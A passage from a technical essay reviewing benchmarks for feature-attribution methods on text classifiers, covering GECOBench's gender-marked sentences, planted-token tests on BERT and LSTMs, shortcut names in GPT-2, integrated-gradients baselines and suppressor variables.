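In new-embedding BERT and tuned-embedding BERT, the attention layers stay fixed, so training can change only the output layer and the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. "She" occurs in many training sentences, nearly always with the same label, so training repeatedly shifts its embedding in one direction. "Kitchen" occurs equally often with every label, so the shifts in its embedding largely cancel out. After training, the gendered words should therefore stand out more in the embeddings. Several attribution methods work directly on the embeddings, so this would raise mass accuracy whether or not the original embeddings contained a stereotype.

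The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also makes the results harder to interpret. Wilming and colleagues chose it separately for each variant so that every model would pass the same accuracy threshold. It was 2,000 times as high for tuned-embedding BERT as for fully tuned BERT. The embeddings of fully tuned BERT probably changed very little, which would explain why its explanations resemble those of output-only BERT. That fits the mechanical explanation as well as it fits the idea that the original embeddings are biased.

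One comparison could in principle tell the two apart. Training the embeddings from scratch erases whatever bias they contained, while fine-tuning starts from the old values and may keep some of it. If this bias were the main cause of low scores, new-embedding BERT should have better explanations than tuned-embedding BERT. In 2024, tuned-embedding BERT scored slightly higher. This is only weak evidence against bias as the main cause, because tuned-embedding BERT's learning rate was 100 times that of new-embedding BERT, which may have been high enough to overwrite most of the old values.

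An easy control would repeat the experiment with marked words that involve no stereotype. For example, the classifier could distinguish sentences containing "Monday" from copies containing "Tuesday" instead. If changing the embeddings improves explanations just as much in this control, gender bias isn't needed to explain the result on GECO.

#### Do the more biased models have worse explanations?

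In 2024, Wilming and colleagues also measured the bias of the models' predictions. For each pair of matched versions, they took the probability that the model gave to "male" for the male version and to "female" for the female version, and averaged the absolute difference between the two. A model that handles both versions equally well gets zero. These are the results for the all-words set, with the models in order of their explanation scores:

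| Model | Explanation score | Average difference in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | highest | 0.81 |
| Tuned-embedding BERT | second | 1.07 |
| New-embedding BERT | third | 1.60 |
| Output-only BERT | low | 1.78 |
| Fully tuned BERT | low | 0.17 |

In the first four rows, the difference grows as the explanations get worse, as the bias explanation predicts. Fully tuned BERT doesn't fit this pattern. It treats the two versions most alike, but its explanations are among the worst. If low mass accuracy indicated a biased model, this model should have been among the most biased.

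The measure has a weakness, because a model that is almost certain of every answer gets a value near zero however it reached them. The small model was never pre-trained but still gets 0.81 points, so pre-training cannot be the only source of the difference.

#### "Kitchen" and the full stop

Mass accuracy treats all unmarked words alike. Suppose two explanations of "He cooks in the kitchen." both give 0.5 to "He". The first gives the remaining 0.5 to "kitchen", and the second gives it to the full stop. Both score 0.5, but only the first suggests a stereotype. This matters for GECOBench because several methods assign importance to the full stop in the sentence that Wilming and colleagues display. The attributions would be more informative if the importance on unmarked words were divided into three groups, namely words with a known gender stereotype, other content words, and words such as "the"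 along with punctuation. If pre-training bias causes the excess importance, it should fall mainly on the stereotyped words.

The published scores also average over the versions of each sentence. If explanations scored 0.5 on female versions and 0.3 on male ones, the average would be 0.4, the same as if they scored 0.4 on both. The average therefore doesn't show whether there is a gender bias.

### The same effect in brain scans

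Several of the same researchers ran a similar experiment with images, where no word could carry a stereotype. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. The lesions in each image were either all round or all irregular, and a neural network had to tell which. The lesion pixels were known to be the correct explanation. Some networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and others on telling men's brain scans from women's. The researchers then fine-tuned between one and all five blocks of layers.

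Explanations generally improved as more blocks were fine-tuned, although for some methods the improvement levelled off or slightly reversed. Explanations also improved with model accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues treated accuracy as a possible confounder, so they scored only the 2,371 test images that every model had classified correctly, then repeated the analysis with models of similar accuracy. Among these models, those pre-trained on brain scans had consistently better explanations than those pre-trained on photographs. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that features learned for objects such as cats and dogs remain in the network and contaminate the heat maps.

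This supports the broad claim that pre-training leaves BERT with features that draw importance away from the right answer, but not the narrower claim that those features are gender stereotypes. The networks with the better explanations had themselves been pre-trained to distinguish men from women. The comparison is loose because an image network differs from BERT in many ways, but it shows that the benefit of fine-tuning on GECO could have arisen without any gender bias.

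### How to isolate the bias

The most direct test would vary the bias and keep everything else the same. In 2024, Wilming and colleagues proposed, as future work, pre-training language models on text with an artificial bias of known strength and checking whether the explanations get worse as the bias grows. A tester could avoid new pre-training by using an existing model such as FairBERTa, which was trained on automatically rewritten text. The tester could fine-tune it on GECO alongside a model of the same design trained on the original text, using the same layers and learning rates for both. If stereotypes from pre-training lower mass accuracy, FairBERTa should have better explanations, and the improvement should be largest in sentences about kitchens and cars.

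Fine-tuning would take little computing time. Wilming and colleagues did 464 training runs for their 2024 experiment, including the search for good learning rates. The runs averaged 68 seconds each and took about nine hours in total on one graphics processor.

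## What do datasets with planted words add?

Many GECO sentences express gender twice, as in "She loves her dog", so a tester can't tell which of the marked words the classifier used. Datasets with planted words avoid this redundancy. A planted word is an artificial token that a researcher inserts into texts to determine their label, and the labeling rule can be designed so that the classifier needs every planted token. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests important because they show what the model relies on under controlled conditions, which human highlighting can't do.

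### Planting a rule

Bastings and colleagues begin with an ordinary labelled dataset and add a few nonsense tokens to the model's vocabulary. They insert the tokens at random positions in copies of randomly chosen texts and label each copy according to the rule. They then add these copies to the original training set, making it 20% larger. They also train a second model of the same design on the originals alone, and build a test set in which every text contains the planted tokens.

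They use three kinds of rule. In the single-token rule, one token decides the label. In the token-in-context rule, that token counts only if a helper token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, two tokens must both be present, and whichever comes first decides the label. Here the rules are applied to the positive review "a truly moving film". The token names come from Bastings and colleagues, but the sentences are invented:

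| Rule | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | a truly zeroa moving film | negative |
| Token in context | a truly zeroa moving contoken film | negative |
| Token in context, helper missing | a truly zeroa moving film | positive, as before |
| Ordered pair | a zeroa truly moving onea film | negative |
| Ordered pair, reversed | a onea truly moving zeroa film | positive |
| Ordered pair, one missing | a zeroa truly moving film | positive, as before |

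The two-token rules imitate a real problem. Bastings and colleagues note that a sentiment classifier may ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 out of 10". The "7" means little without the other words, and the words mean little in another order. The training data includes texts that contain only one token of an ordered pair and keep their original label, so that neither token predicts the label by itself. Neither token alone would therefore be a correct answer under the statistical association property.

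The first step, before scoring any explanations, is to check that the model has learned the rule. The BERT models trained on the mixture classified at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly, for every rule and dataset. The models trained without planted words got 50%, the same as guessing. On ordinary test texts, planting lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models still worked as normal classifiers.

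This check works because the label of a planted text has nothing to do with its original content. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give a general version of the argument. They keep each original label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add a marker that matches the new label. A two-class classifier that ignores the marker has an expected accuracy of at most

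max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a model that ignores the marker can expect only 50% accuracy, so anything clearly better must come from the marker. Without this step, high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the marker. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark in which the background of a photograph always revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird. The benchmark counted only the background as correct, but a model could also do well by using the animal alone.

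They also warn that a classifier can use the absence of a marker. If every text contained either "zeroa" or "onea", a classifier could look only for "onea" and label everything else negative, which would make it hard to say which token explains a negative label. The mixture used by Bastings and colleagues largely prevents this because it includes texts with neither token. The classifier has to judge those texts on their content, so it must recognise both tokens.

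Near-perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier ignores all other words. "Moving" may still raise the score for "positive" a little when "zeroa" overrides it. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test on texts where the rule always contradicts the original label, and got very similar results.

### Scoring the top of the list

Bastings and colleagues have a developer in mind who looks at the few highest-ranked words to find out what a model has picked up. Their main score is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens that the rule needs (one or two). If D is the set of test texts, then

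precision at k = (1/|D|) × Σ |topₖ(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k

Here topₖ(x) is the set of the k highest-ranked tokens in text x, and planted(x) is the set of planted ones. The other score, mean rank, is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens:

mean rank = (1/|D|) × Σ min{ r : planted(x) ⊆ topᵣ(x) }

Suppose a method ranks the tokens of "a zeroa truly moving onea film" in the order "onea", "film", "moving", "zeroa", "truly", "a". Only one of the top two tokens, "onea", is planted, so the precision is 0.5. The other planted token, "zeroa", is in fourth place, so the rank is 4, while a perfect explanation would have a rank of 2.

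Unlike mass accuracy, precision at k penalises omissions, which is fair here because the classifier needs both tokens to apply the rule. Mean rank then shows how far down the ranking the omitted token is. In one experiment with ordered pairs, two versions of the gradient had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but the version with the higher precision ranked the second token much lower, with a mean rank of 21 compared with 13.

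### The simplest method wins on BERT

The experiments used short extracts from film reviews, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Each of these three sources had three rules, making nine datasets. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time. The table gives the average and lowest precision at k across the nine datasets.

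| Method | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average | LSTM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient, average of the entries | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
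| Integrated gradients, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

On BERT, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) reached 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets. On the LSTM it was one of the worst methods, while integrated gradients did best. A method that passes on one type of network therefore needs testing again on another. It also needs testing on more than one rule, because on the LSTM, gradient times input found every single planted token, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews with the token-in-context rule. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

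Both versions of the gradient start from the same 768 numbers per token and differ only in how they reduce those numbers to one. On BERT, this choice changes the average precision from 0.98 to 0.42. Bastings and colleagues believe it also explains a poor result in an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the numbers and found only 12–13% of the single tokens planted in film reviews.

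BERT's design may explain this. Before the first layer, a normalisation step takes each token's embedding, subtracts the average of its entries and divides by their spread. Adding the same amount to all 768 entries therefore does not change the output. This means that the entries of a gradient taken before this step must sum to zero, so their average is only rounding error. These errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary, so an important token can end up at the top or bottom of the ranking. This fits the results for long reviews, where the averaged gradient ranked the single planted token first about 40% of the time but gave it a mean rank of over 130.

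*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* also finds, without using planted tokens, that simpler attribution methods do well on models fine-tuned for one task. These methods generally do less well on models tuned to follow instructions, so the advice to use the gradient norm may not carry over to chatbots.

### What counts as an empty text?

The results of integrated gradients on BERT depend heavily on which baseline represents an empty text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended all-zero embeddings because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding would represent the least important word possible.

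On BERT, this baseline gave the same precision as gradient times input on all nine datasets, to two decimal places. The match held whether the software took 100 or 1,000 steps along the line, and whether it explained the raw score or the probability. Bastings and colleagues report the match but don't explain it. The normalisation step is again a likely cause. Because it divides each embedding by its spread, shrinking the embedding to a half or a hundredth of its size barely affects the later layers. The classifier's output then stays constant along nearly the whole line and jumps only at zero, so integrated gradients has almost no gradient to add up. On the LSTM, the two methods gave different results.

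Other candidates for the baseline are the padding token, which fills up short texts, and the mask token from BERT's pre-training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token because BERT has learned to treat it as a stand-in for any word. The padding token gets no such training, so its embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that the model's output for the baseline should be near zero. The output was 0.05 for 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. For a single token, both outputs were similarly far from zero (1.36 and 1.40), so the mask token is not neutral in very short texts.

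In the planted-word test, the mask baseline raised the average precision of integrated gradients to 0.65, still far below that of the gradient norm. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT saw unknown-word tokens during fine-tuning but no mask tokens.

The problem is worse for models that predict the next token, which include most chatbots. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that these models have no token they have learned to treat as missing information. Zeros and padding are unlike anything they were trained on.

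### Why does GECOBench rank the methods differently?

Wilming and colleagues found integrated gradients to be the best method on BERT, while the plain gradient did much worse. The two benchmarks use different scores, and that alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose a nine-word sentence has one correct word, and three methods explain it as follows:

| Explanation | Correct word | Other eight words | Precision at 1 | Mass accuracy |
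|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 each | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 on one word, 0.1 shared by the rest | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.05 each | 0 | 0.6 |

Explanation A ranks the correct word first, so its precision is perfect. Its mass accuracy is 0.2 because the other eight words together receive 0.8. Explanation B ranks a wrong word first but gives the correct word a share of 0.4.

The gradient norm is likely to produce explanations like A. It can't be negative and is rarely zero, so nearly every word gets some importance, and in a long sentence these small amounts add up. A developer who reads only the top of the list won't notice them, but mass accuracy counts them all.

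Explanation C shows the effect of a score's sign. Bastings and colleagues rank words by how much they support the prediction, so a strongly negative score puts the correct word last. Wilming and colleagues drop the sign, so the same score counts as high importance. Dropping the sign can help integrated gradients, which can give negative scores, but not the gradient norm, which is never negative.

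Zhou and colleagues added markers, such as a watermark or a blurred area, to photographs of birds and scored attribution methods with a measure very similar to mass accuracy. They trained 100 networks with completely random labels, and 70% of these networks exceeded 95% accuracy, which they could do only by using the marker. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all the importance on the marked area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the importance on marked areas that covered 40% of the image. These networks, like GECOBench's small model, had no pre-training that could explain the shortfall.

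The baseline is a less promising explanation for the conflict. Wilming and colleagues ran integrated gradients with the default baseline of the Captum library, which is zero. If this had shrunk BERT's whole embeddings to zero, integrated gradients should have done about as well as gradient times input, as it did for Bastings and colleagues. In GECOBench, integrated gradients did clearly better. The software may have shrunk only the part of the embedding that represents the word and left the part that represents its position, a change that the normalisation step would not cancel.

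GECOBench also sums a token's entries before taking the absolute value, which on BERT could leave only rounding errors for a plain gradient. Captum's saliency method avoids this by taking absolute values first. Its guided backpropagation method doesn't, and on BERT it should be the same as the plain gradient, so its poor results may be weak evidence against it.

The tasks differ as well. "Zeroa" is new to BERT, so all of its associations come from fine-tuning, whereas "she" occurs many times in the pre-training data. Computing both precision and mass accuracy for each benchmark's existing attributions would show how much of the conflict is due to the scores, without training any new models. On GECO, precision at 1 would be the better choice, because one marked word can be enough.

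### Real names as planted words

Nonsense tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses actors' names instead. Its dataset, ActorCorr, pairs arbitrarily chosen actors so that one name appears only in positive training reviews and the other only in negative ones. In one pair, Tom Hanks appears in the positive reviews and Nicolas Cage in the negative ones. The reviews are cut to two sentences, and each replacement name has the same gender as the original.

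Each test review exists in three versions that differ only in the actor's name, much like the versions of a GECO sentence. But the name doesn't change the correct label, so any change in accuracy shows that the model uses the name. These are the results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name:

| Test reviews | Name tied to positive | Original name | Name tied to negative |
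|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When a review contained a planted name linked to the opposite label, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average, although planted names appeared in fewer than 100 of the model's 24,862 training reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified nearly every review with a name linked to the opposite label. Even when only 80% of a name's reviews had the matching label, accuracy fell by 4 points at a frequency of 0.1%.

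Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that process the name. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a random name of the same length. They copied the internal values of one component from the second run into the first and measured how much the output changed. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and these moved information about the label from the name's position to the end of the text, where the model gives its answer. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it stores at the name's position can't depend on the text after the name.

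To check this account, they transferred only the relevant values from a run with the "negative" name into a run with a random name. This reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching off the heads reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point. These results give stronger evidence than accuracy alone of what the model uses, because they identify the components through which the name acts.

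They also turned the finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. For each token, it multiplies the attention a head gives the token by the label information the head would carry from it, then sums the results over the most influential heads. They tested how well a method's scores separate planted names from random names in the same reviews. A planted name doesn't need to rank at the top or receive a large share of the importance to pass this test. The new method and LIME both did better than integrated gradients, but the comparison favours the new method because they designed it around the mechanism they had found in these data. They also warn that when a model does use the whole sentence, the method may highlight the final full stop, because information from the other words can accumulate there.

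### Attributions with nothing to find

Kamp and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which no word predicts the label. Besides the shuffled punctuation marks described earlier, they made two datasets, one with random rows of full stops and commas and one with random rows of "table", "the" and full stops. Every row has 20 tokens and a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

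Even so, the top-ranked token was not spread evenly over positions or kinds of token. The table shows the average distance from an even spread for the six attribution methods, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum).

| Data | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
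| Punctuation marks, each used once | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations depend less on position but more on the kind of token, so the newer model isn't simply better. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position preference. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its value was 0.66, and it strongly favoured the start of the row. The preferences also varied between seeds by more than chance would explain. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the attribution method, the model and the random seed together produce these preferences, which is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that use a single training run.

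The preferences persist after a model has learned its task. In a follow-up experiment, the models had to recognise texts about causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six sentence orders, so no position deserved more credit than another. Both models scored above 0.98 on the F1 measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. For BERT, the top-ranked word was still somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts, which have no causal phrase to highlight.

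The plain gradient succeeds with planted words despite its strong bias toward certain positions. This bias has little effect on precision at k when one token scores far higher than all the others. It couldn't help either, because Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random positions.

The marked words in GECO are not randomly placed, because the subject usually comes near the start of an English sentence. A method biased toward the start would therefore gain mass accuracy without revealing anything about the classifier. A method biased toward the end would lose mass accuracy, because every GECO sentence ends with an unmarked full stop. In these experiments, BERT's position bias was mostly toward the end, which could partly explain why several methods gave importance to the full stop in GECOBench.

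Training a classifier on GECO with randomly shuffled labels would measure this effect. The pronouns would then carry no information about the labels, so each method's mass accuracy would show how much importance the method gives the pronouns because of their position or form. This would be a better chance level than random scores, which favour no position.

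## Is a word related to the label the same as a word the model uses?

The two are not the same. GECO marks the words related to the label, but a classifier may ignore some of them or rely on others. A very good classifier can even need an input that has no relation to the label. Researchers therefore disagree about what a correct explanation should highlight.

### Association or use?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the features an explanation highlights should be statistically associated with the target. People use attributions to find faults in models and data, to discover unknown relationships, and to decide what to change in the world. In each case, they assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target. A radiologist, for example, will assume that a highlighted patch of tissue is related to cancer, and may reject the model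 if it isn't. A method that highlights unrelated features therefore can't reliably serve any of these purposes. Haufe and colleagues treat this statistical association property as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

The argument is weakest in its claim about what people take for granted. A developer who wants to know which inputs can safely be dropped needs a list of every input the model depends on, whether or not it is related to the label. Haufe and colleagues mention this developer themselves, alongside a regulator worried about a protected attribute and a physician worried about misleading correlations, and say that no single explanation can serve all three.

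Jacovi and Goldberg put faithfulness to the model first. They reject human-provided correct answers because these reflect what the model should do, and an explanation of a wrong prediction should be as accurate as one of a right prediction. GECO's marks don't come from anyone's opinion, but a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can still lose points. For example, if "her" misled a classifier in "He takes her to a hospital", an explanation that correctly highlighted "her" would lose points. This may be one reason why scores on GECO fell when misclassified sentences were included.

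Faithfulness has its own problem, which is that nobody has defined a model's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

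The imaginary classifiers that used only "she" or only "her" violate the assumption about two models, because they agree on every version of the cat sentence for different reasons. The independence assumption fails whenever words interact. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, because every explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it is wrong.

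In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two kinds of Shapley values and think the choice between them depends on the purpose. When filling in features that haven't been revealed yet, the interventional kind ignores any connection between them and the known features, while the observational kind uses those connections. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when all features are independent.

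Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational Shapley values still gave it importance, even though the model did not use it, because it is correlated with features such as waist size. Giving importance to an unused feature would not help someone who has been refused a loan and wants to change the bank's decision. In a test on real loan data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. But in a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking found more of them. For most applications, Chen and colleagues favour explanations that are true to the model.

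In 2024, Wilming and colleagues adopted this vocabulary, describing GECO's correct answers as "true-to-the-data". The term fits only loosely, because observational Shapley values can also give importance to features unrelated to the label.

### An input that cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs. The label y equals a signal z, which is 1 or −1. One input contains the signal plus some noise s, and the other contains only the noise:

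x₁ = z + s,  x₂ = s

The signal and the noise are independent, so x₂ has no relation to the label. Suppose that s is also 1 or −1, with equal probability. There are then four equally likely cases:

| y = z | s | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier given only x₂ can do no better than chance. One given only x₁ can be right 75% of the time, because x₁ determines the label when it is 2 or −2 but gives no information about it when it is 0. One that computes x₁ − x₂ is always right, so the best model uses x₂, which is a suppressor.

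Most attribution methods give credit to x₂, even though it is unrelated to the label. The gradients are 1 and −1, so both inputs look equally important. In the second row, gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and interventional Shapley values give the same result, while observational Shapley values split the credit equally. Crediting x₂ also improves scores on deletion tests, because replacing x₂ with 0 lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%.

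In a more general version of this problem, Wilming and colleagues found the same behaviour in LIME and in counterfactual explanations, which seek the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. The methods that assigned the suppressor no importance all used both the model and statistics of the data. One of them was the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is closely related to the baseline in GECOBench. Here the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

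If someone edits x₂ in the second row from −1 to 1 and leaves x₁ alone, the model's output changes from 1 to −1. But if the noise itself changes from −1 to 1, x₁ rises along with x₂ and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues conclude from such examples that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. I would say, more narrowly, that anyone who says a model "uses" a feature needs to state what else is allowed to change.

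Haufe and colleagues give an example in which age is a suppressor. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to decide whether a reading is high. Gender can also be a suppressor. Suppose a hiring test gives women lower marks than equally capable men. A model that adds points back for women will show high importance for gender, even though it uses gender to remove a bias. It is hard to say how often suppressors affect real explanations, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that this may differ a lot between fields.

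### Could "her" be a suppressor in GECO?

An unchanged pronoun in the subject-only set seems at first to fit the example well. Let z be the gender of the subject and s the gender of the other person, with 1 for female and −1 for male. The four rows of the table correspond to "She takes her to a hospital", "She takes him", "He takes her" and "He takes him". The sum x₁ measures how feminine the sentence is overall, and a classifier using this sum would have to subtract the other person's contribution.

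But x₁ isn't a word, and the classifier can read the subject's gender directly from "she" or "he" without using the object pronoun. Even if it did compute the sum and subtract the other person's share, "her" would raise the score in one step and lower it by the same amount in the next. The word would have no net effect on the output, so a faithful explanation would assign it no importance.

A word that shows who "her" refers to is a more plausible suppressor. For example, a hypothetical classifier might add 1 for each feminine pronoun, subtract 1 for each masculine pronoun, and subtract 1 for "Eleanor", then label the text female if the total is positive.

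| Sentence | Pronouns | "Eleanor" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sells her horse. | 1 + 1 | | 2 |
| He sells his horse. | −1 − 1 | | −2 |
| She meets Eleanor and thanks her. | 1 + 1 | −1 | 1 |
| He meets Eleanor and thanks her. | −1 + 1 | −1 | −1 |

"Eleanor" occurs in one female and one male sentence, so it is independent of the label. Without it, the last sentence would score 0 and the classifier couldn't label it. A faithful explanation of that sentence divides the importance equally between "He", "her" and "Eleanor", so its mass accuracy is only 1/3. GECO has contained such names. In a 2024 example, "Aunt Eleanor" stays the same when "She" becomes "He".

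A simpler classifier could label all four sentences from "she" and "he" alone, so these sentences show only that suppression is possible. Wilming and colleagues name suppressors as a possible cause of low scores, but they rely on earlier work and don't identify any in GECO. Confusion between people can't explain the shortfall in the all-words set, where everyone in a sentence has the same gender.

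### Words that matter only together

The ordered pairs of Bastings and colleagues cause the opposite problem, because neither planted token predicts the label on its own. An explanation that divides all the importance between the two tokens is as faithful as possible, but it completely violates the statistical association property.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that examining one feature at a time isn't enough. The simplest example has two independent features, each −1 or 1, and a label that is their product. Knowing one feature leaves the label at even odds, while knowing both determines it. (Their own version uses 0 and 1, which doesn't quite work, because a 0 already fixes the product.)

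Looking at features together brings suppressors back, however. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Suppose the reading is 129. If C was 110, breakfast accounts for the whole reading, since 85 + 44 = 129. If C was 10, breakfast accounts for only 89, and diabetes would explain the other 40. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely once the reading is known, and ordinary Shapley values make it look as if carbohydrates protect against the disease.

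Their remedy is to calculate how much information one feature gives about the label when the other features are set artificially. An artificially set glucose reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about the label and gets no importance. The method requires knowledge of what causes what, which the data alone usually can't provide. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) instead start with a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and convert its weights to reduce the credit given to suppressors. On the image benchmark XAI-TRIS, their method gave less importance to unrelated features than other methods did.

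GECO's subject-only set contains interactions too. "She says he is ill" is labelled female and "He says she is ill" is labelled male, although both contain the same words. The covariance baseline gives each word the same score in both sentences. If "she" and "he" are equally associated with the label and the other words have no association, the baseline puts half the importance on the wrong pronoun. A faithful explanation of a good classifier could score higher than the baseline, so the baseline isn't an upper bound on this set.

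Some language researchers distrust single-word associations altogether, as Gardner and colleagues do in *Competency Problems*. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two questions that their argument runs together: whether a feature is informative about the label, and whether the correct label would stay the same if the feature changed. The answers differ for the examples so far:

| Input | Related to the label by itself? | Does changing it change the correct label? | Does a good model use it? |
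|---|---|---|---|
| "She" as the subject in GECO | yes | yes | yes |
| "Kitchen" in unbalanced text | yes | no | it may |
| One of two features whose product is the label | no | yes | it has to |
| The suppressor x₂ | no | no | the best one does |
| "Kitchen" in GECO | no | no | it has no need to |

In GECO's all-words set, most words related to the label also determine it, which is why the marks there are so clear. In ordinary text, the words related to the label often differ from the words that determine it.

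### What can a low score mean?

Suppose a classifier has to label "He cooks in the kitchen". In the simplest case, it relies on one word and the explanation highlights one word:

| | Explanation highlights "he" | Explanation highlights "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on "he" | faithful, high score | unfaithful, low score |
| Classifier relies on "kitchen" | unfaithful, high score | faithful, low score |

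A low score can therefore result from a problem with the method or with the model. A high score is also ambiguous, and more dangerous, because a method can get one by failing to show that the classifier relies on a stereotype. For example, a method with the statistical association property would never highlight "kitchen" on GECO, even if the classifier depended on it.

A classifier that relied only on "kitchen" would fail on the matched versions, but an accurate classifier can still give the word a small weight. Suppose it adds 3 for "she", subtracts 3 for "he" and adds 1 for "kitchen". It labels both "She cooks in the kitchen" (4) and "He cooks in the kitchen" (−2) correctly. A faithful explanation gives "kitchen" 25% of the importance in either sentence, so its mass accuracy is 0.75. The missing 0.25 correctly reflects the classifier's use of a stereotype, even though that use never changes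 the label.

This example also suggests a limit on how much a stereotype can explain. In a linear classifier, the unmarked words push the male and female versions in the same direction. If that push were stronger than the effect of the pronouns, one of the two versions would get the wrong label. When "kitchen" is the only unmarked word with any effect, a faithful explanation of an accurate classifier must therefore score above 0.5. A score of 0.25 would require the unmarked words to have three times the total effect of the marked ones but nearly cancel each other out, in many sentences. BERT isn't linear, so this is not a proof. But most methods scored below 0.25 on the subject-only set, and stereotypes seem unlikely to be the main reason.

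Wilming and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that they don't expect any method to score perfectly, because correctness with respect to the data is only one goal of explanation and may not be a method's main purpose. That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of association, but it doesn't support their further conclusion that low scores indicate a biased model. Low scores could indicate bias only if the attributions were faithful enough to reveal it, and then the scores wouldn't reflect a flaw in the method. The same score therefore can't be used both to rank the methods and to diagnose the model without separate evidence about one of them. Wilming and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that developers can't tell whether an attribution reflects model bias or some other artifact.

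### What if the attribution reflects neither?

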